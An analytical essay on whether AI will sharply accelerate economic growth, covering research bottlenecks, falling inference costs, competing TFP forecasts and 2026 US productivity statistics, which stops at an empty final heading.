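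In at least one activity, the share of work left to people has recently shrunk faster than 17 percent a year. By Anthropic's own estimate, the share of its research and development that AI can't yet complete with only high-level supervision fell by a quarter between March and August 2026. So a rate of 17 percent a year is clearly possible for some kinds of cognitive work, though this isn't evidence that hospitals or building sites could change as quickly. After a decade at that rate, people would be doing about a sixth of what they do now. Whether the whole economy could keep it up that long depends mostly on physical tasks and on the rules about who may do them.

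The same race takes place within AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people become the limiting factor, however good AI gets at the other tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a lab could run short of data, not just people or computing power.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that verification will be the last weak link. Even if AI does 99 percent of the work, people still have to check it, and that remaining 1 percent prevents an explosion. This is correct in a model where every task is essential, but output can still increase hugely without becoming infinite. If human checking accounted for 1 percent of costs and machines did everything else perfectly, output would be 7 times as high with σ at 0.3 and 100 times as high with σ at 0.5, before anyone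 moved from other work into checking. A hundredfold increase over 15 years would mean average growth of about 36 percent a year.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of tasks, and AI may be unable to do some of them even when it is excellent at the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a field could advance with a given budget. That depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

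To estimate how strong bottlenecks are, Benjamin Jones draws on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs to research were complements in all of them, and the estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. The study was about how different people's contributions combine, not those of people and machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own field. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

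Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research but took over no new tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. This is more than the 50 percent gain in Jones and Tonetti's formula for the same share and σ, because a laboratory can shift its budget to the remaining tasks. If AI could replace only half of the non-human inputs, and not the telescopes, centrifuges and buildings that make up the rest, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

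Taking over human tasks makes far more difference. The table assumes a σ of 0.5 and infinitely productive machines.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25 percent | 4-fold |
| 50 percent | 9-fold |
| 90 percent | 225-fold |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over about half of what human researchers do, however intelligent the machines are. At that share they would have to be infinitely productive, but if they took over 80 percent of human tasks, becoming ten times as productive as they are now would be enough. Benjamin Jones uses this to qualify Amodei's "country of geniuses". Millions of AI geniuses can transform a field in which most of the work is thinking, but not one in which more than half of the human work has to happen outside a computer. These speed-ups are also only initial,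 because progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

Drug development is one of his examples of a field that relies heavily on experiments. Suppose experiments and trials make up half the cost of a new drug, and AI does everything else perfectly at no cost. If the company then spends its whole budget on experiments, the formula gives a fourfold speed-up. If experiments were only a tenth of the cost, as they might be in a more theoretical field, the speed-up would be 100-fold. These shares are illustrative, but it should be possible to measure them for real fields.

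*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the remaining work. A company may have to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites, work out what unclear regulations require, and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states. The cost of trials deters investment even when researchers have strong laboratory models, as they do for osteoporosis. This is especially true for chronic diseases that require many patients.

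AI could still help by choosing better drug candidates, so that fewer trials fail. But to predict which drugs will work in people, it needs detailed data from people, especially from small early studies, and those data come from the same slow trials that AI is supposed to speed up.

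## Working out what falling inference costs add

In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by roughly 80 to 90 percent a year. Output grows far more slowly than these prices fall, because a cheaper machine raises output only once it costs less than the person doing the task, and then only in proportion to how much the economy spends on that task.

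### The price of a fixed level of performance

AI companies charge by the token and publish their prices, but tokens from a better model are worth more, and two models may need very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. To track the price of the same work over time, researchers pick a test score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

Epoch AI used six tests to measure how quickly the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 percent for $0.12. The price of matching GPT-4 on these questions had fallen 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line through the models in between.

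Epoch AI's estimates of how fast inference costs fell ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The data end in early 2025, and the range is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the older figures leave out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The older figures are also unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that were tuned to the tests or saw the questions in training.

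Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, deal with the first problem by pricing the whole test. They multiply the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fit the equation

log(price of running the test) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × date

The last coefficient, b₂, measures how quickly the price changes when the score stays the same. The equation uses a transformed score because the score can't go above 100 percent. The main results include a model only if no earlier model was both cheaper and better.

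| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90 percent confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in prices each year. The software estimate uses only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices didn't fall. When they include every model, the falls shrink to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. The larger figures apply to a customer who always switches to the best deal, which many companies don't do.

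The average also combines very different rates of decline for easy and hard work. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

Later evidence points to a similar overall rate. Epoch AI compares two models that each solved about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The first needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and the second needed 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough estimate for AI in general is that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

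Some estimates of how fast costs fall are much higher. A forum post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, gives halving times of 1.0 to 2.4 months for a coding test called Aider Polyglot, depending on the method used to fit the trend line. The same data therefore imply a yearly fall of anywhere from 31-fold to 3,000-fold.

### Competition, hardware and better algorithms

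Prices can fall because AI has become cheaper to run or because sellers are accepting lower profits. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models can't charge much more than the cost of the chips, so if prices fall faster in the wider market, that suggests competition is reducing profits there. They then remove the effect of falling hardware prices and attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and smaller models that imitate larger ones.

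| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The figure for competition is the least certain, because the confidence intervals for open-weight models and for the whole market overlap widely. Competition is also the source least likely to last, since prices can't stay below costs for long.

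Gundlach and colleagues seem to slightly overestimate how fast hardware gets cheaper. They assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, but the title of the study they cite refers to a 30 percent improvement in performance per dollar, which is a 23 percent fall in cost. Correcting this would raise algorithms' contribution on the science questions from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold. With either figure, better algorithms have lowered the cost of AI more than better chips have.

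### What the newest models cost

The best available model has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

When Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the test constant, scores on the science questions improve at roughly half the usual rate, so about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. Holding cost constant makes much less difference in mathematics and software.

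Other measures give different rates. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90 percent less to run in 2030 than in 2025. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that list prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

| What stays the same | Change in price in a year | Source |
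|---|---|---|
| The size of the model | Falls at least 1.6-fold (forecast) | Gartner |
| The model's place in the market | Falls 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold | Du |
| The score on a test | Falls 5-fold to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Being the best model available | Rises 3-fold to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

These rates are compatible. A mid-range model in 2026 costs somewhat less than a mid-range model did in 2025 and does much more.

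Price comparisons from 2026 show the same split between token prices and the cost of completing a task. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, now reports a cost per task, which is the total cost of running a model on its index of tests divided by the number of tasks. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it matched the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40 percent of the cost per task. Someone tracking only OpenAI's token prices would have missed that the cost of a top score had fallen by more than half.

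Two of Google's releases show that token prices can be a misleading guide to the cost of using a model. Gemini 4 Neon costs 25 percent less per token than Gemini 4 Carbon, according to a comparison table by the software developer Simon Willison. But Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the saving per task at about 17 percent, so Neon apparently uses more tokens per task. Earlier in the year, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* noted that a model from Google's cheaper Flash range had cost more to test than the previous Pro model.

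The rising cost of the best models matters more the longer it lasts. Toby Ord argues that it will persist because recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Users pay for those outputs every time, whereas a company pays for training once. Epoch AI agrees that the initial cost can be high but expects it to fall quickly, as smaller models learn to imitate the large one and newer models reason more concisely. In its example, using the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 for the job. At the fastest rate of decline in Epoch's range, the price drops to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

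Suppose a person would do that job for $5,000. AI would match that price after one year if costs fell tenfold a year, after 17 months if they fell fivefold, and after about two years if better algorithms were the only source of savings and cut costs threefold a year. A delay of a year or two hardly matters to a forecast for 2040. The delay could be longer if Epoch AI is right to warn that very small models may never work well as agents, and that models trained to imitate other models tend to do better on tests than in real use.

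Many customers don't buy the best model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Model release exhaustion* that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, come from models below the state of the art. The six models that account for most of those tokens cost about 2.5 percent as much as Claude Fable 5.

### When a machine becomes cheaper than a person

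Economists turn these prices into a productivity gain with Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes

rise in output = the task's share of all costs × the percentage saving on the task

Suppose a task costs $50 when a person does it, and the task makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs. At first AI can do it for $200, so nobody uses it. When AI's price falls to $20, companies switch and save $30, or 60 percent, each time. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.6 percent fewer resources and use the freed resources for something else.

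| AI's price for the task | Who does it | Extra gain from this price fall (percent of output) | Total gain (percent of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | People | 0 | 0 |
| $20 | AI | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $2 | AI | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| $0.20 | AI | 0.036 | 0.996 |

The price falls tenfold with each row, but the gains shrink because less is left to save. Even if the AI were free, the total gain couldn't exceed 1 percent. At $5, the economy has nine-tenths of the possible gain, and if the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it takes only 12 to 17 months to get there from $50. Companies may take much longer to adopt the AI, but automating the task still raises output only once.

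The table assumes that people don't want more of the task when it gets cheaper. If they bought so much more that total spending on it stayed at 1 percent of the economy, every further tenfold fall in price would add about 2.3 percent to output (1 percent × the natural logarithm of 10). If prices fell that much every year, this one small task could double the usual growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, spending on AI won't fall as its price falls if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is at least one. AI's share of spending is therefore a useful test of the growth models. The falling share of income that goes to computers suggests that the table's assumption is closer to the truth, at least for earlier kinds of computing.

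If it is, lasting growth requires more tasks to keep becoming almost free. Adding one percentage point to annual growth would require this to happen each year to tasks worth about 1 percent of costs. Growth of 30 percent a year from this source alone would require it to happen to tasks worth 23 percent of each year's costs (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3).

The cost of using AI also includes the cost of its mistakes. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026), from a company that sells data to investors, works out the cost of a typical job for an AI agent. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 uses $0.60 worth of tokens, and PitchBook puts the cost of a failure at $17. If the model succeeds 65 percent of the time, each completed job costs about $0.92 in tokens and $9.15 in failures, or about $10 in total. Free tokens would cut that total by 9 percent, while raising the success rate to 90 percent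 would cut it by about 75 percent. The $17 figure is an assumption, but for any job where mistakes are expensive, reliability matters much more than the price of tokens.

### Why two forecasts differ tenfold

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the same theorem to the whole economy. The paper, which first appeared in 2024, forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points a year. Both papers calculate the gain by multiplying four inputs.

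| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| **TFP gain over ten years (percent)** | 0.7 | 6.8 | 9.7 |

The largest difference is in the first row. Acemoglu's 19.9 percent comes from a 2023 study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, and Aghion and Bunel assume that 60 percent of tasks means a similar share of GDP. AI systems now complete projects that were far beyond the models of 2023, which is a reason to use a higher figure than Acemoglu's. But the two studies define exposure so differently that this progress doesn't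 show the 60 percent figure is right.

The second row accounts for falling prices. Both figures start from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share constant. Aghion and Bunel let the cost fall by 22 percent a year, which makes AI 12 times cheaper after a decade and raises the share to about 50 percent. If the cost halved every year instead, AI would be about 1,000 times cheaper after a decade and the share would reach about 80 percent.

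The 22 percent figure covers only the cost of computing. It leaves out better algorithms, which account for the largest part of the fall in costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, AI becomes 12 times cheaper in 13 to 19 months and 1,000 times cheaper in three to four years. Judging by this input, both forecasts look too low. The true share may still rise more slowly than token prices suggest, because companies also have to pay for installing the system, checking its work and correcting its mistakes.

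Changing the price assumption doesn't close the gap, however. Even if AI were worth using for every task it could affect, Acemoglu's formula would give only 0.31 points a year, so the other inputs would have to change too.

The savings in the third row come from experiments in which people worked with an AI assistant. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain for customer service staff and a 40 percent gain for professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel use a later, higher result for customer service staff and add an experiment with programmers. None of these experiments measured what a company saves when AI does the whole job. In the $50 example, the saving at a price of $2 is 96 percent. Using that figure in Aghion and Bunel's calculation raises their forecast from 0.68 to about 1.6 percentage points a year.

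Evidence on adoption points the other way. Peter Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected their organisation's employment or productivity. Executives may not notice small gains, but they would probably notice a large saving on half of all exposed tasks. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* also accounts for likely adoption rates and the links between industries. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which is between the two forecasts.

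Estimates made in this way vary widely. Haskel and Corrado, who call the method "task accounting", cite a review in which the predicted gain in labour productivity growth ranges from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. Some of the forecasts also cover different decades. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025), a summary of published estimates, lists a Goldman Sachs forecast of just under 1.5 points a year for the ten years after companies have widely adopted AI, whenever that happens.

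Aghion and Bunel check their result against history. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom. If AI had a similar effect, it would add slightly more than their formula suggests. They expect this gain to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, as the gains from electricity and computers did.

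The formula can't produce a sharp acceleration whatever numbers go into it. If AI could do every task, was always worth using and cost nothing, the first three inputs would all be 1 and the gain would be 57 percent over ten years, or less than 6 points a year. This isn't evidence against growth of 30 percent, because the formula takes the amount of capital and the pace of invention as given, and the arguments for very fast growth depend on both changing.

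### Cheaper researchers

Aghion and Bunel deliberately leave AI's effect on research out of their calculation. They note that AI that helps produce ideas could raise growth permanently, but say the size of this effect is hard to estimate. It could easily be larger than all the effects they include combined.

Suppose research makes up 3 percent of an economy's costs and AI halves that cost. Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5 percent of output. But if the economy keeps its research budget the same, it can afford twice as much research, which at returns of 0.32 eventually raises technology by 25 percent. The theorem's figure is smaller because it includes only the savings on research, not the benefits of the new ideas to the rest of the economy.

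If research costs kept halving, growth would stay higher for as long as that continued, even without the feedback loop from output to research. Cheap inference therefore supports the case for faster innovation much more than the case for large cost savings.

But a fall in price doesn't always produce more research, because when an AI company cuts its profit margin, its chips do no more work. Of the 11.7-fold yearly fall in the price of solving competition mathematics, a factor of 2.5 may be due to competition between AI companies. The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from hardware and algorithms, and only the algorithmic part, a factor of 3.3, lets existing chips do more.

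Research may need the best models, and those cost more each year. A laboratory can run last year's model far more cheaply, but that doesn't help with research tasks that only a newer model or a person can do. Gundlach and colleagues add that testing a new model is becoming more expensive, which could slow AI development itself, since developers need those tests to tell whether a change has worked.

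### Tasks that have no price yet

For many of the tasks AI can do well, it is already much cheaper than a person. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) puts that model's average cost at $0.58 per task, which would buy one minute of work from someone paid $35 an hour. If a company still employs people for work like this, the price of tokens probably isn't the reason. The AI may make too many mistakes, or the company may not have reorganised its work to use it.

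Other tasks, such as rewiring an old building, have no price to track because no AI system can do them. Researchers can measure a price only once some model has reached the required score, so a price trend can show how soon a new ability will become cheap, but not when AI will acquire it. In Epoch AI's example, an AI must do the job for $50,000 before researchers can use the trend to estimate when it will cost $500.

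## Checking productivity statistics for an acceleration

If AI already saves companies money or speeds up their research, output per hour should be growing faster than it used to. Labour productivity in US nonfarm business grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is about the average since 1947. Growth appeared to have sped up in the third quarter itself, when the annual rate was 3.6 percent, compared with an average of 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

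### Reading the release

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the main figures from the preliminary release of November 5. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at 0.1 percent, and the difference of 3.6 percent is productivity growth. An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in the three months, so an error of a quarter of a percent in measured output would change the annual productivity figure by about one percentage point.

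Single quarters are nearly useless for spotting a trend. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release for the second quarter, quarterly productivity growth in the business sector ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 percent over six quarters, while growth measured over four quarters stayed between 2.0 and 3.0 percent.

The release also shows that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year in the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. That is 0.7 percentage points faster than in the previous cycle. Other starting points give different averages because the pandemic distorted the figures. When restaurants and hotels closed, the people who lost their jobs mostly produced less per hour than those who kept them. If one worker produces $100 an hour and another $40, laying off the second raises the average from $70 to $100, though nobody has become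 more productive. The effect reversed when people went back to work.

| Year | Productivity growth (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | −1.5 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |

The first three figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of March 2026, and the last two include November revisions reported in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), from the Polish business newspaper Parkiet. The average is 1.6 percent for all five years but 2.5 percent for the last three. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) also gives 2.5 percent for early 2023 to mid-2026. Starting in 2023 makes the acceleration look larger because it leaves out 2022, a very bad year.

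Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, considers the pandemic swing in productivity mostly spurious and measures growth from mid-2022, after the swing had reversed. Productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since then. This matches the average for the whole cycle, so 2.2 percent seems a fair estimate of recent growth.

### What the December revision may change

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) plans to publish a revision of the preliminary figure on December 8. The revision will probably be upward, because the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent on November 25, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

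Nonfarm business produces about 76 percent of GDP. If all the extra output came from that sector and hours stayed the same, the sector's output growth would rise by 0.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.2 points. Productivity growth would then be about 4.8 percent for the quarter and 2.4 percent over the year. The quarterly figure looks more striking, but both reflect the same extra output.

Revisions can also reverse each other, so a low early estimate isn't proof that AI is failing to raise productivity. The Bureau first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent. It cut the figure to 0.3 percent in June (Quartz, 2026), then raised it back to 0.8 percent in September. In November, it raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

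### From output per hour to technology

Even a well-measured rise in labour productivity can come from more equipment or harder work. The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly series that separates these from changes in technology. Averaging its four quarters from mid-2025 to mid-2026 gives the following:

| Step | Change (points) | Annual growth left (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | – | 2.0 |
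| Remove capital deepening | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove harder use of people and machines | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove changes in the workforce | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Capital grew by 3.0 percent and hours by about 0.4 percent, so capital per hour grew by 2.6 percent. Assuming a capital share of 0.4, this contributed 0.4 × 2.6 ≈ 1.0 percentage point to growth in output per hour. The workforce figure is what remains of that growth after subtracting both the capital contribution and the bank's own estimate of TFP growth, which is 1.1 percent before the adjustment for harder use.

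The largest correction is for utilisation, which is how intensively companies use the workers and machines they have. A restaurant with ten staff serves more meals on a busy night than on a quiet one, so its output per hour rises even though its methods haven't improved. Nobody records how hard people work, so Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball developed a method that infers utilisation from the length of the working week. When demand is strong, employers tend to lengthen shifts, push people harder and run machines for longer at the same time.

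The calculation takes the change in hours per worker in each industry, after removing the long-run trend. It multiplies that change by an estimate of how much extra output such changes have brought in the past, adds up the results across industries, and subtracts the total from TFP growth. Suppose a factory's working week rises by 1 percent, and past increases of that size came with 1 percent more output than the extra hours could explain. The method then attributes 1 percent of the factory's output to harder use.

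The −0.4 percent result doesn't show that technology went backwards. The adjusted series went from 2.4 percent growth in the third quarter of 2025 to a 2.2 percent fall in the second quarter of 2026, and American technology surely didn't reverse in nine months. The method could also subtract part of a real gain if companies stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, and their remaining staff worked longer hours as a result.

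Still, growth in adjusted TFP has been weak for more than one year. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that labour productivity has risen clearly since 2022, while adjusted TFP has grown only modestly. It concludes that workers have better tools, but that the broader gains TFP should capture have not yet arrived. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*, which uses slightly older data, estimates that adjusted TFP grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026.

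Capital deepening may be an effect of AI, since companies are buying equipment to run it. Productivity gains from working people and machines harder tend to reverse, because there is a limit to how hard they can be worked.

### Workers who drop out of the count

The adjustment for the workforce is small in the table, but its size depends on the source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed 0.4 percentage points of growth in 2025 to more skilled and experienced workers. That is about half a point more than the San Francisco figures imply, although the periods and methods differ.

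There is also some doubt about how many people are working. The Bureau estimates hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, and corrects the survey once a year using state unemployment insurance records. In March 2026 that correction lowered the estimate of hours for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The estimate of output didn't change, so measured productivity went up. Together with a strong first estimate for the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth for the business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

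The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) points out a possible flaw in the annual correction. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the monthly survey, where reporting them carries no risk, but leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The correction could therefore subtract workers who are still employed.

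If the records missed an extra 0.5 percent of hours in one year, that year's productivity growth would be about 0.5 percentage points too high. The March revision suggests the effect on the average since 2019 is much smaller, probably no more than 0.2 points. An error of 0.2 points would still be more than a quarter of the apparent improvement over the previous cycle.

### Data centres and imported chips

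Building data centres affects the statistics before anyone uses the AI they will run. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion for chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion. GDP counts only domestic production, so it rises by $4 billion. News reports that credit AI investment with a large share of economic growth often count the full investment without subtracting the imports.

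The effect on productivity is even smaller. Building the data centre takes electricians and engineers, so hours worked rise along with output. Construction raises output per hour only if these workers produce more per hour than the average worker.

Subtracting imports works only if statisticians use the same price index for chips in both investment and imports. Suppose $300 billion of imported equipment gets better, and the investment index treats this as a 10 percent fall in price but the import index as only 5 percent. Real investment is then $333 billion and real imports are $316 billion. The difference of about $17 billion appears as American output that nobody produced. This would add less than 0.1 percent to US business output, so it can't account for much of the acceleration.

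Chips matter more when they enter the capital stock. Growth accountants weight each kind of capital by what it must earn in a year, including enough to cover its loss of value. If investors require a 7 percent return, a building that loses 3 percent of its value a year must earn 10 cents for each dollar invested, while a chip that loses 30 percent must earn 37 cents.

For example, suppose a country's AI chips are worth 2 percent of its annual output and their number grows by half each year. They must earn 0.74 percent of output, so they add 0.37 percentage points to capital deepening. If accountants assumed that chips lose only 15 percent of their value a year, they would record 0.22 points and credit the other 0.15 to TFP. Chips in a building that has no power yet cause the opposite error, because they count as capital before they produce anything.

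### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose that these corrections worked perfectly. Growth would still vary from year to year, and it takes time to tell a new trend from a run of good years. Assume that annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.3 ÷ √n. By the usual statistical test, a rise stands out when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so

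years needed = (1.96 × 1.3 ÷ rise in growth)²

For a rise of one point this gives 6.5, or roughly seven years of data. Even with that much data, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 50 percent, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. The last column shows how long it takes to reach an 80 percent chance.

| Rise in annual growth (points) | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
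|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 28 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent is 0.7 percentage points over almost seven years, or about 1.4 standard errors. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six. The acceleration is more likely than not to be real, but it would not be very surprising if it disappeared.

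The formula is optimistic in treating the old average as known exactly. If that average comes from only 12 years of data, detecting a one-point rise takes about 14 years instead of seven. But rebounds often follow bad years such as 2022, so long averages are more reliable than the formula implies.

The San Francisco Fed notes that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only once it was well under way. Its study uses a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy alternates between long spells of high and low average growth, to judge which kind of spell the latest data resemble.

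A sharp acceleration would be easier to detect. At 30 percent growth, one year of data would be enough, and none of the corrections discussed here is nearly large enough to hide it. The statistics can therefore rule out that a sharp acceleration has already begun, but they can't show whether AI is adding half a percentage point to annual growth.

### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve, in which the cost of reorganising hides a technology's early gains, comes from a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. To earn more later, companies redesign jobs, clean up data and retrain staff. This work is investment, but the national accounts mostly don't record it as investment.

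If a company's staff make 100 units in 100 hours, and the company moves 5 of those hours to reorganising around AI, it sells 95 units for the same 100 hours and its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The company still produces as much as before, but part of what it produces is a better way of working, which it doesn't sell.

Later, the reorganisation raises the company's output to 110 units in 100 hours. Statisticians see more output from the same recorded inputs and count the whole increase as TFP growth, though part of it is the return on capital they never counted. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and later grows too fast, tracing a J shape.

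The error in measured TFP growth is roughly

(income share of the hidden capital × growth of that capital) − (hidden investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

Suppose hidden investment is 1 percent of output and grows by 50 percent a year, while hidden capital earns 0.5 percent of income and grows by 20 percent a year. The error is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 points, so measured productivity growth is too low. Years later, hidden investment has levelled off, and hidden capital earns 4 percent of income and grows by 10 percent a year. The error is then +0.4 points. Measured productivity growth could thus rise by 0.8 points while the true rate of technological progress stayed the same.

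The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. The correction is large, but it accumulated over decades and depends on inferring the hidden investment from companies' market values.

The J-curve is a plausible account of how companies adopt technology, but it is hard to test with productivity data. It can explain weak growth as a sign that companies are investing and strong growth as a sign that they are reaping the benefits. For the J-curve to be good evidence about AI, researchers need a separate measure of how much companies spend on reorganising.

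### Missing prices for AI services

Real output is spending divided by a price index, so measuring it accurately requires an index that accounts for changes in quality. If people spend $10 billion on AI subscriptions in each of two years, and the price of the same quality of service halves, they receive twice as much in the second year. Without an index that tracks quality, statisticians would record no growth.

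How much this matters depends on who buys the service. When a law firm buys AI, the service is an input to its legal work. Understating the service lowers the AI company's measured output and the law firm's measured inputs by the same amount, so GDP is still correct, but the law firm looks more productive than it is and the AI company looks less productive. The error affects GDP only when the buyer is a household, a government or a foreign customer, or when the purchase counts as investment.

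If such buyers spent 0.1 percent of GDP on AI and its price fell fivefold in a year, the statistics would miss about 0.16 percentage points of growth (0.1 × the natural logarithm of 5). This estimate is probably too high, because the fall in the price of achieving a given test score overstates the typical customer's gain. But the error would grow if AI became a larger part of household spending.

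Ordinary software shows some sign of a related problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. Suppose a supplier adds an AI assistant to its office software and charges 20 percent more. If statisticians treat the increase as inflation, measured real output is unchanged. If the assistant is worth the extra money to customers, real output should have risen by 20 percent. Many customers didn't ask for the assistant, so the true increase is presumably somewhere between zero and 20 percent.

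### Whether AI is behind the acceleration

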